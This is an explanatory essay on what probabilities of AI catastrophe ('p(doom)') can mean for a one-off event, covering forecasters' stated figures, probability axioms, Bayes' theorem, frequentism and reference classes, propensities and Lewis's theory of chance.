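# What probabilities of AI catastrophe mean for a one-off event

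## The numbers people give and the event they are about

Probabilities of AI catastrophe are numbers, usually percentages, that people give for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death. Researchers exchanged such numbers for years without much public notice until 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger replied on X to a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that people there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the post the next day.

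The event Hubinger meant is fairly clear. By about September 2036, AI either will or will not have caused the death of every human being. GDN Online noted that he did not say how this would happen, so it is unclear whether a pandemic would count if terrorists had designed the germ with an AI's help. He called the risk from existing models low and said he worried that the technology might soon improve itself.

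The number is harder to check. Someone who gives 11% still expects people to be alive in 2036, and someone who gives 1% allows that everyone could be dead, so neither outcome would contradict either forecast. The outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Hubinger also gave only a lower bound, ">10%", which both 11% and 95% satisfy. What would make his estimate true or false therefore depends on what the 10% measures, which is a question more about probability than about AI.

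### p(doom) and its many events

People usually call such a figure p(doom), with "p" for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. The term remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.

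The term "p(doom)" does not specify an event or a date. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* lists the main differences in how people use it, following the writer Isaac King. Some people count dystopias in which humans survive, while others count only extinction. Some count only events before a date such as 2040. Some include disasters that people cause by misusing AI, while others include only those in which the AI itself works against human aims. Estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning. Part of this range reflects real disagreement about the future, but part may come from people answering different questions, and it is impossible to tell how much from the percentages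 alone.

People easily confuse the dates in these forecasts. Jacob Coxon, the colleague who had resigned, wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay critical of such numbers, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year and came to 10% over ten years, the probability of extinction before the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. Hubinger's own figure for 2030 could well be lower, since he was worried about systems that do not exist yet.

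Accounts differ on what event Dario Amodei's 25% refers to. Asked on stage in September 2025 for his p(doom), Anthropic's chief executive said he hated the term, then put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well". He named no date and did not mention extinction. Axios, which hosted the event, explained the question in *Amodei on AI* (2025) as one about AI destroying humanity, while a post about the same exchange described it as whether AI "ends in disaster". An earlier remark, quoted in the overview *Experts are highly concerned*, gave 10 to 25% for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could still leave billions of survivors.

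Later accounts narrowed the outcome to which Amodei had given a 25% chance. Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* stayed closer to his words and interpreted them as covering threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the 25% among statements that had "echoed" Hubinger's position on extinction. Nothing Amodei said on stage suggests that he thinks human extinction is more likely than Hubinger's minimum, but a reader of the Axios article would reasonably conclude that he does.

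One person can give several figures. In the spring of 2023 Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment research at OpenAI, gave 10 to 20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead, as Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. In the same weeks he gave about 50% for a wider event, in which humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Lists of p(doom) figures tend to print the 50%. Hinton has also given two figures, but his seem to concern the same event. In 2024 he put the danger above 50% on his own impression of the arguments, and at 10 to 20% once he allowed for what other people thought. In August 2026 he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In September he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed a not unreasonable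 estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Formal studies define their event more carefully, and the event is often much milder. In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. For each risk, the experts divided their probability for 2025 to 2030 among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms, as examples of "catastrophic" harm, so an event could qualify without killing anyone. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts on average gave a catastrophic outcome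 a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Assuming that governments and companies instead make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%.

Scribner printed a chart of these results in an article about how AI could kill everyone. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, which is about twice Hubinger's floor, but readers can learn very little about extinction from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets yet another threshold, calling a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people. It reserves "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover.

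### The arithmetic

Mathematics cannot settle which of these figures is right. It does fix which of them one person can hold together. A probability is a number attached to an event, and it obeys three axioms, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933:

- No probability is negative: P(A) ≥ 0.
- An event that is certain has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

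(The full theory extends the last rule to infinite sequences of events.) These rules imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because A and not-A cannot both happen and one of them must. They also imply that if A cannot happen without B, then A is at most as probable as B. In that case, B consists of two mutually exclusive parts, "B with A" and "B without A". The first part is just A, and the probability of the second cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A).

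Extinction would involve more than a million deaths, so someone who gives more than 10% to extinction by AI before 2036 must also give more than 10% to AI killing a million people by then. But a high probability of a million deaths doesn't imply a high probability of extinction. Under the study's assumptions, the Delphi panel's 21.5% is a ceiling on extinction from dangerous capabilities by 2030, and the probability of extinction could still be close to zero. Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the 24 risks, because the risks overlap. A cyberattack by a dangerously capable system, for example, might count under two headings. The figures imply only that the probability of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the largest of them. Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%, so Amodei's 25% and 75% leave nothing for a future that is merely mixed, though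 he was presumably speaking loosely.

Many statements about AI risk have an "if" in them, and for these one needs conditional probability. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

The probability of A given B is A's share of the probability that remains after excluding every possibility in which B fails. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control for good if it builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment. He was giving a high probability of losing control if that condition is met, without saying how likely the condition is. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, also on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. A person who accepts Irving's 50%, thinks there is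 a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years and sees no other route to disaster should report a ten-year figure of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Someone who agrees completely about how dangerous the technology is, but puts the chance of superintelligence at 80%, should report 40%.

Bengio reached his 2023 estimate of about 20% partly in this way. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a somewhat more than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives a little over 25%, so he must have lowered the figure for some other reason.

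Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it connects the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E with its probability afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose an engineer gives 10% to the hypothesis that a new AI system has a harmful goal its developers did not intend. A test raises an alarm for 60% of systems that have such a goal and for 10% of systems that do not. (These numbers are invented.) The overall probability of an alarm is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15, so if the alarm goes off, the engineer's probability for the hypothesis rises to 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%. A colleague who started at 1% and trusts the test just as much ends up at a little under 6%. They agree that the alarm is six times as probable if the system has the goal as if it does not, but they reach different conclusions because they started with different probabilities.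 Bayes' theorem does not determine what the starting probability should be, and that is a large part of the disagreement about AI catastrophe.

The last tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If eight billion people are alive, and there is a 10% probability that all of them die and a 90% probability that none do, the expected toll is 800 million, although neither outcome has that toll. An insurer has good reason to care about expected value because it is roughly the average loss per policy over many policies. An event that can happen only once has no such average, so anyone who relies on expected value for it needs another reason.

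### Four things "10%" can report

This arithmetic works on any numbers that obey the axioms, so it doesn't settle what the numbers are about. Axios ran into this problem when it tried to explain p(doom) to its readers. It wrote that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The shorthand describes someone's state of mind, whereas an aircraft's safety figure should rest on tests and past flights.

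Philosophers distinguish four things that a probability might mean, which can have different values even for a single coin toss. Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone can look. Half of the coin's past tosses came up heads, which is a frequency. The chance of heads, a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes, was one half while the coin was in the air. On the usual view it is now 0 or 1, because the coin has already landed. A gambler who feels lucky may be 70% confident of heads, and that confidence is a credence. But the gambler's evidence supports heads only to degree one half, which is an evidential probability.

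How someone supports a figure doesn't show which reading of it is right. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* sorts the ways of defending a figure to a sceptic into inductive, deductive and subjective, and a credence, for instance, could rest on any of them. Hubinger's wording doesn't decide between the readings either, because "I personally think" sounds like a report of his confidence and "it is >10%" sounds like a claim about something outside him.

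If the 10% is a frequency, it is the share of similar cases that end in extinction. But humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody agrees on which other cases are similar enough to count. If the 10% is a chance, it is a feature of the world in 2026, much as a half-life is a feature of radium, but no one can rerun the decade many times to measure it.

AISafety.info treats p(doom) as a credence, like the confidence of a sports fan who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning and might bet at odds of 4 to 1 against it, even if the two teams have never met. A single event gives almost no check on whether such confidence is well placed, and, as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects, there are no comparable predictions to check it against. If the 10% is instead an evidential probability, it is a claim about how strongly the known facts and arguments support extinction by 2036, and Hubinger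 could be sincere but mistaken about that. But without precedents, it is hard to say what rule turns that evidence into 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

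## Frequencies and the choice of comparison class

Frequentism, the view that a probability is just a frequency, is the most concrete of the four readings because anyone can check a frequency by counting. The English logician John Venn set out this view at length in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and the mathematician Richard von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach developed it in the twentieth century.

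Actual frequentism takes the share in a group of cases that really exist. Hypothetical frequentism takes the value that the share would approach if the series of cases went on for ever. Von Mises defined probability as this limit:

P(A) = lim n(A)/n as n grows without end,

where n(A) is the number of cases with the attribute A among the first n. However small a margin one chooses, there is a point in the series after which the share stays within that margin of P(A). Von Mises also required the series to be random, in the sense that no system for picking out cases in advance (every third toss of a coin, say) changes the limit.

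Both versions attach the probability to a series, and von Mises accepted that a single event therefore has none. He refused to apply his theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. He also denied that an individual has a probability of dying, but Broad (1937), reviewing his work, noticed that his argument for this raised a separate problem. Broad's example is a Mr Smith who turned 40 in 1937. On von Mises' definition, it is meaningless to ask for the probability that Mr Smith will reach 41, because he is one man and not a series. Von Mises argued instead that Mr Smith belongs to several groups with different death rates, such as English men, English people and Europeans, and that nothing singles out one of them. That difficulty would remain even if Mr Smith had a probability of his own. An AI catastrophe faces both problems, since it can happen only once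 and people can compare it with many different things.

### Hájek's objections and two replies

The philosopher Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against actual frequentism in 1997 and fifteen more against hypothetical frequentism in 2009. Some of the first set use simple arithmetic. If a coin is tossed once and then melted down, actual frequentism implies that its probability of heads was 0 or 1, however fair the coin. If a coin is tossed 101 times, the probability cannot be exactly one half. Nor can a finite count produce an irrational probability, although physical theories can predict one. If the present decade is the only member of its class, actual frequentism implies that the probability of extinction by 2036 is also 0 or 1, and that every forecast in between is false. Hájek accepts that counting is a good way to estimate probabilities, but he denies that probabilities are frequencies.

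Hypothetical frequentism defines an event's probability as the limit its relative frequency would approach in an infinite series of trials that never happens. No coin would survive infinitely many tosses, and it is unclear what fact about the world determines how they would have gone. A fair coin could even come up heads every time, which would make the limit 1. The limit also depends on the order of the cases. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles between east and west. The results in order of time repeat the pattern heads, heads, tails, so the share of heads tends to 2/3, but the same results ordered from west to east along the track alternate between heads and tails, so the share tends to 1/2.

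In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger (2022) replies that a frequentist need not believe the infinite series exists. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows. Zero is a good approximation of this ratio for a very large sphere, even though no infinite sphere exists. Steeger argues that one half likewise approximates the share of heads in a long but finite run of tosses. This deals with the problem of order fairly well, because only the finite run has to exist. But the account covers only shares that are roughly stable in actual trials, and there have been no trials of human extinction.

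*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) offers a more ambitious defence. For Vervoort, an outcome has a probability only if an experiment can be repeated under the same conditions and the share of trials with that outcome then settles to within some margin. The margin typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, so 10,000 trials fix the share to within about one percentage point. The conditions include how the experiment is started and how the result is observed. Vervoort's answer to the train example is that the trials must stay in the order in which they happened.

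This definition rules out one-off events. Vervoort writes that it makes no sense to speak of the probability of a dictator starting a world war, because nobody can repeat the experiment, though one might attribute a "subjective *likelihood*" to it. An intermediate category, "quasi-probabilities", covers shares that people can calculate even though the conditions keep shifting. For example, a new vaccine could change how often a hospital division has a certain number of patients. Vervoort also allows that philosophers might speak of probability more widely, since an all-knowing experimenter might find conditions under which even human actions show stable frequencies, but gives no numbers for such cases.

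A consistent frequentist should therefore say that Hubinger's 10% is not a probability. This position is coherent, but people who hold it still have to decide whether extinction is likely enough to justify slowing AI development. The term "subjective likelihood" also needs to be explained.

### Counting the safe years

Most people who use frequencies to forecast AI catastrophe are less strict. They look for a group of similar cases, which philosophers call a reference class, and apply its frequency to the new case. Venn saw that one case can belong to several classes with different frequencies. He supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis), and asked whether to send John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, there. The frequency of benefit is at most 10% among Englishmen and 90% among people with consumption.

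Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. If there are good figures for two overlapping classes but none for the overlap, as with Smith, he thought no conclusion follows. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, disagrees about such cases. But both start from accurate frequencies in the wider classes, and the record for AI catastrophe consists entirely of years without one.

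The raw frequency of AI catastrophe is zero, whether the record covers four years or seventy, but few people would conclude that there is no risk. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which avoids this result. It gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that an event will happen next year if it has not happened in any of the past n years.

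To derive the rule, suppose that the event has the same unknown probability p every year, and that for any given p the years are independent of one another. Suppose also that, before any years have passed, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely, which is an application of what philosophers call the principle of indifference. For a given p, the probability of n safe years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is

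P(n safe years) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the probability of n + 1 safe years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the probability of n safe years, gives the probability that next year is safe given that the first n were, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of a catastrophe next year is therefore 1/(n + 2). The same method gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) for a catastrophe within the next m years.

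The result depends heavily on when the counting starts. It could start with the first members of our species, with the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, or with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

| Counting starts | Safe years (n) | Catastrophe within a year | Catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% |
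| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Late 2022 | 4 | 17% | 67% |

The count from 1956 happens to agree with Hubinger's "greater than 10%" over a decade, but it gives his estimate only weak support. The rule assumes that the annual risk is constant, while Hubinger was worried about systems that do not exist yet. A count that starts with those systems has no safe years, and the rule then gives a 50% probability of catastrophe in their first year. Anyone who had applied the rule to AI in 1956 would have given catastrophe a 91% probability within ten years.

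Applying the rule separately to several events can also break the axioms of probability. No first AI catastrophe has begun on a Monday since late 2022, so the rule gives a 1/6 probability that one will in the next year. It gives the same probability for each of the other six days. A first catastrophe can begin on only one day of the week, yet the seven probabilities add up to 117%. To avoid this, a forecaster has to decide in advance which possibilities to treat as equally likely, and cannot work that out from the record. Extinction raises a further problem because nobody would be left to record it, so every count will contain only years without extinction, however high the risk was.

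### Technologies, extinctions and displaced species

Other proposed classes consist of events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Optimists often point to new technologies, many of which people feared and none of which has wiped out humanity. Pessimists reply that steam engines and vaccines could not pursue aims of their own or design their successors. The number of past technologies is also unclear, since the steam engine and the steam locomotive could count as one or two. The rule of succession gives the next technology an 8% probability of causing extinction if there have been ten so far, and 0.1% if there have been a thousand.

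Past extinctions give a very different estimate. More than 99% of the species that ever lived have died out, but over an enormous period. If a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, its risk of extinction is around 0.001% per decade. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, which suggests a lower risk. But no earlier species could build a technology capable of destroying it, so the fossil record contains no cases of the kind Hubinger has in mind.

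The displacement of one species by a more capable one suggests a much higher risk. Neanderthals and Denisovans were living in Eurasia when modern humans spread there from Africa, and both are now extinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a related worry the "gorilla problem", because the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. But researchers still disagree about how much climate and small populations contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, who also interbred with modern humans. Rats do very well alongside humans despite being much less intelligent. People also design and train AI, which no displaced species did with its rival. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters choose among such comparison classes by intuition.

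### Whether the other readings escape

In "The reference class problem is your problem too" (2007), Hájek argued that the problem of choosing a comparison class remains even if we stop treating probabilities as frequencies. An event can have a different probability under each description of it, and he thought any theory informative enough to guide our decisions would have to say which description counts. If a probability is a physical tendency of a set-up, we have to decide whether the set-up is, for example, "AI development in 2026" or "AI development at Anthropic under its present rules". If it is the support that evidence gives, we have to decide how to divide up the possibilities before weighing them. A theory that accepts any consistent set of credences avoids the problem, but only because it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 1%. Hájek called theories that avoid it in this way "no-theory"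 theories.

Hájek proposed treating conditional probability as basic. Extinction then has a probability only given one description or another. Vervoort makes a similar point with an example. Bob knows only that one bus comes every hour, and gives a probability of 5/60 to catching it in the next five minutes. Alice can see the whole city from a tower and gives a probability close to 1. According to Vervoort, they are talking about different events, because they observe in different ways. But Bob has to decide whether to wait, and he would do better to use Alice's number. Hájek admits that his proposal doesn't settle which probability to act on.

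Medicine provides a test of his claim about credences. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should treat a patient's risk as a credence, partly to avoid the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that this misidentifies the difficulty, since a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations matter. A defender of credences could argue that an ideal reasoner never chooses a class because she considers everything she knows at once, but she would still have to choose how much weight to give each similarity, and her estimate would depend on that choice. Giving equal weight to the counts from 1956 and 2022 yields about 40% for the next ten years, while weighting them nine to one in favour of 1956 yields about 18%.

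Hájek's claim is less convincing for physical chance. If the complete state of the world fixes the chance of extinction, there is no comparison class to choose. But nobody can describe that state, so anyone estimating the chance still has to compare similar cases.

Even if every reading of probability faces the reference class problem, it is much worse for some events than for others. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for any one individual. An insurer with a million policies can therefore tolerate it. Someone forecasting human extinction has only one case, and the choice among the three starting points for counting safe years is enough to move the ten-year estimate from 0.003% to 67%.

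### The forecaster's record

One can still read the probability of a one-off event as a frequency, but across the forecaster's predictions instead of repetitions of the event. When Hubinger gives extinction 10%, he groups it with everything else to which he gives 10% and claims that about one in ten of those things will happen. Forecasters call this agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. One can check it by counting, at least for a weather forecaster who has announced a 10% chance of rain on several hundred days.

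But the forecaster's record has a reference class problem too. It could include all of Hubinger's forecasts, only those about AI, or only those about human extinction within ten years, of which there may be just one. Two forecasters can also both be perfectly calibrated and disagree about the same day. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives 60% on half the days and 0% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group and never on the others. If they give 30% and 60% for tomorrow, their records do not show which number to use. The second forecaster presumably knows something about tomorrow that the first does not, such as a change in air pressure, and that knowledge justifies the 60%. Hubinger likewise needs a reason to put extinction among his 10% forecasts rather than his 1% forecasts, and his record on other questions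 cannot provide it.

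## Objective chance and whether AI catastrophe has a true probability

If Hubinger means his 10% as an objective chance, he assumes there is a true p(doom) that he and other forecasters could get right or wrong. Whether that number exists depends on what an objective chance is and whether a one-off event can have one.

### Propensities

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held a frequency theory of probability until the 1950s. He gave it up partly because of quantum physics, which assigns a probability to what a single electron will do. In the double-slit experiment, closing one slit changes the probabilities of where an electron lands, even for a single electron. Popper inferred that the probabilities belong to the whole experimental arrangement and are as real as Newton's forces.

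Popper had also found a fault in his own account of single events. Suppose someone throws a loaded die many thousands of times, and it lands on six a quarter of the time. For three throws in the middle, they swap in a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the series is still about 1/4, but the probability on each of those three throws is surely 1/6. A frequentist can reply that the three throws belong to another series, made up of throws with a fair die. But then the physical conditions of a throw determine which series it belongs to, so Popper concluded that the probability might as well belong to those conditions. He called it a propensity, meaning a set-up's tendency to produce an outcome.

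Donald Gillies defended a long-run version of the propensity theory in 2000, in which a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce a certain frequency over many trials. Experiments can test such a propensity, but nobody can repeat the conditions of 2026, and Gillies treats the probabilities of single events as subjective. Ronald Giere proposed in 1973 that a propensity belongs to a particular set-up on a particular trial, so an unrepeatable event can have one. David Miller, who worked with Popper, attributed the propensity to the state of the whole universe at the time, since anything nearby might affect the outcome. Giere's and Miller's versions allow extinction to have a propensity, but no experiment could measure it.

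Both versions face an objection. A fragile glass shows its fragility by breaking when dropped. Popper gave two answers about how a propensity shows itself, in long-run frequencies and in single outcomes, and *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* finds the same problem in each. A fair die lands on six only with probability 1/6, and even in a long series of throws, the frequency of sixes is near 1/6 only with high probability. So anyone who explains probability by propensities has to use probability in the explanation. A defender could treat propensities as basic, like electric charge, but then the word would tell us little about what a 10% propensity is.

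### Humphreys' paradox

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that propensities seem to break the rules of probability. Suppose that a lamp emits a photon, a particle of light, towards a half-silvered mirror. The photon has an 80% propensity to reach the mirror and, if it does, a 50% propensity to pass through. It cannot pass through without reaching the mirror. (The percentages are invented.) The definition of conditional probability then gives:

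P(pass) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

P(reach | pass) = 0.4 / 0.4 = 1

P(reach | not pass) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

These are sensible credences for someone who learns what happened at the mirror and wonders whether the photon got there. But a propensity is a tendency to bring something about, and nothing that happens at the mirror can affect whether the photon reached it. The photon's propensity to reach the mirror should therefore be 80% whether or not it later passes through, which contradicts both results. Similarly, one can ask how probable it is that a developer skipped its safety tests, given that a catastrophe followed, but this probability isn't a propensity, because the catastrophe can't cause the developer to skip tests the year before.

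Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, later distinguished at least three versions of the paradox and concluded that no reply had removed its main consequence, that conditional single-case propensities are not standard probabilities. Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, thinks one can solve the original paradox by denying that backward propensities exist and adopting Alfréd Rényi's 1955 axioms. These axioms take conditional probability as basic and can leave some conditional probabilities undefined. Lyon adds that a more general problem remains.

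Humphreys thought that long-run theories avoid the paradox, because one can count how many of the photons that passed through had reached the mirror. But *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that even Gillies' theory faces a variant of the paradox, because it identifies propensities with objective probabilities. One could instead hold that propensities produce chances without being chances, but then something else has to explain what a chance is.

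### How chance should guide belief

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), started from what people should believe when they know a chance. Suppose you are sure that a coin about to be tossed has a 50% chance of landing heads. You then hear that it landed heads on 86 of its last 100 tosses. Lewis thought you should still be 50% confident of heads, because past tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance, and you are already sure of that. He called the general rule the Principal Principle:

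C(A | X and E) = x.

Here C is any reasonable set of credences someone could have before getting evidence, X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any evidence "admissible" at t.

Evidence is admissible if it affects your confidence in an outcome only by affecting your confidence about its chance. Lewis had no full definition, but he thought facts about history up to time t are normally admissible, as is information about how chances depend on history. A witness's report that the coin landed heads is inadmissible at a time before the toss. Meacham (2005) objects in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* that philosophers don't agree on what counts as admissible, which leaves the principle's content unclear.

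If someone learned that the chance of extinction by 2036 is now 3%, she should be 3% confident that extinction will happen by then. Evidence such as the fate of the Neanderthals or the opinions of people at Anthropic should not change her confidence, although a reliable message from 2037 should. Nobody knows the chance, so Lewis' rule is to average the possible chances, weighted by one's confidence in each. A person who is 60% confident that the chance of extinction is 1%, and 40% confident that it is 25%, should report 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 25%, or 10.6%. She could sincerely write ">10%" even though she is certain that the true chance is not 10.6%.

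### Chances as a summary of history

The Principal Principle does not specify what makes a chance 3% rather than 30%. Lewis hoped to explain this using only particular events and their arrangement in space and time, with no additional tendencies behind them. In 1994 he proposed that the laws of nature are the theorems of the best system, the description of the world's whole history that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. Fit is the probability that a system assigns to the actual course of events. If the best system includes probabilities, those are the chances. For a billion coin tosses, a complete list of results would be extremely informative but far too complicated, while "each toss has a probability of one half of landing heads" is simple and fits well. Schwarz (2014) describes chance on such accounts as a kind of statistical summary of actual outcomes.

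The best-system account handles one-off events better than frequentism does. Suppose that only one atom of some isotope ever exists. A general law relating half-lives to nuclear structure would still give it a half-life, even though there is no frequency to count. An AI catastrophe could similarly have a chance if the best system included suitable general laws about technology and societies. Nobody has found laws of this kind that yield a probability of extinction.

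The best-system account has an awkward consequence called undermining. Consider a tiny world with only four coin tosses, two of which land heads, and suppose that in its best system the chance of heads equals the overall frequency. The chance of heads is then one half, so before the first toss the chance of four heads is 1/16. But if all four tosses had landed heads, the chance of heads in the best system would have been 1. Someone who knows that the chance is one half can therefore rule out four heads, but under the Principal Principle her credence in four heads should be 1/16.

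Lewis had seen the difficulty coming in 1980. In 1994 he adopted a repair that Ned Hall and Michael Thau had worked out:

C(A | H and T) = P(A | T),

where H is the history so far, T is the true theory of chance, and P is the chance at that time. Credence should match the chance conditional on the theory being true. In the tiny world, T implies exactly two heads, so the credence in four heads is 0, and the credence in heads on the first toss is still one half. Once the first toss has landed heads, the repaired rule gives heads on the second a credence of 1/3, against 1/2 on the original rule, but in a world with billions of tosses this difference would almost vanish. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, disputes that the original principle leads to a contradiction at all.

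Undermining might matter more for extinction than for coin tosses. Any laws about human societies would summarise human history, and extinction by 2036 would cut that history short. The best summary could then be quite different from the best summary of a history that lasted another million years.

### If the future is already fixed

Suppose that the laws of physics and the present state of the world determine everything that will happen. Someone who knew both could work out whether humanity will be extinct by 2036, so her credence should be 0 or 1. Lewis counted information like hers, about the laws and the past, as admissible, so her credence should also equal the chance. The chance of extinction is therefore already 0 or 1, and Hubinger's 10% can measure only ignorance about which it is.

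Standard quantum mechanics is not deterministic, but *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) notes that the same problem arises for the Bohmian version, in which particles follow definite paths, and for the many-worlds version, in which branches carry weights. Even with quantum randomness, the objective chance of extinction would not necessarily be a figure such as 10%. For all anyone knows, the chance given the exact physical state of the world in 2026 is 0.001% or 99.999%.

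Barry Loewer's reply, from 2001, is that the best system of a deterministic world could still include a probability distribution over the universe's possible initial states. A uniform distribution is simple to state, and it is informative because it helps to explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. At any later time, the chance of an event is the share of the microscopic states compatible with the world's large-scale condition that lead to it:

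chance of A at t = (measure of the compatible states that lead to A) / (measure of all compatible states).

This rule would assign a chance to extinction by 2036, although nobody could calculate it. Its weak point is the measure, because weighting the microscopic states differently could change the chance.

### Roulette wheels

For some systems the choice of weighting hardly matters. The method of arbitrary functions explains why. Henri Poincaré made the method famous, though *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) credits Johannes von Kries with laying its foundations about ten years earlier. The standard example, which *Less is Different* (2011) also uses, is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black arcs.

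Suppose for simplicity that the speed of the spin alone determines where the wheel stops. As the speed rises, the result alternates between red and black in narrow bands, each of width δ. Now take any smooth probability density over a range of speeds of length L, and let M be its steepest slope. At matching points in two neighbouring bands the density differs by at most Mδ, so the probabilities of the two bands differ by at most Mδ². There are L/(2δ) such pairs, and adding up the differences gives

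|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ MLδ/4.

If L is 1 and M is 4, the probability of red on a wheel with a thousand bands is within 0.1 percentage points of one half, regardless of the density's other features. With two bands, the limit is 50 percentage points, which allows any probability from 0 to 1.

The method still needs some initial density. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) identifies two problems, justifying the density's shape and doing so without assuming probabilities at the start. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens replaces the arbitrary density with facts about frequencies, such as how often croupiers spin the wheel at various speeds. Schwarz had complained that Strevens, in his account of complex systems, takes a probability measure over present states for granted without asking what it represents.

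In *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, Myrvold (2010) instead uses someone's credences as the initial density. If the physics of the wheel leads people with very different credences about the spin to nearly the same credence in red, he calls that credence an epistemic chance. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) explains that this is a hybrid, because it depends partly on what people believe and partly on how the wheel works.

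### Chance at a higher level of description

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that a world can be deterministic in its microscopic details and still contain real chances at a coarser level. Their example is a system whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. At each step, s becomes 2s if it is at most 1/2, and 2 − 2s otherwise. The coarse description records only whether s is at most 1/2 (A) or above 1/2 (B). Starting from 1/7, the numbers run 1/7, 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7, and the letters run A, A, B, B, A, B. Starting from 0.15 gives the same first six letters, but the seventh is A instead of B.

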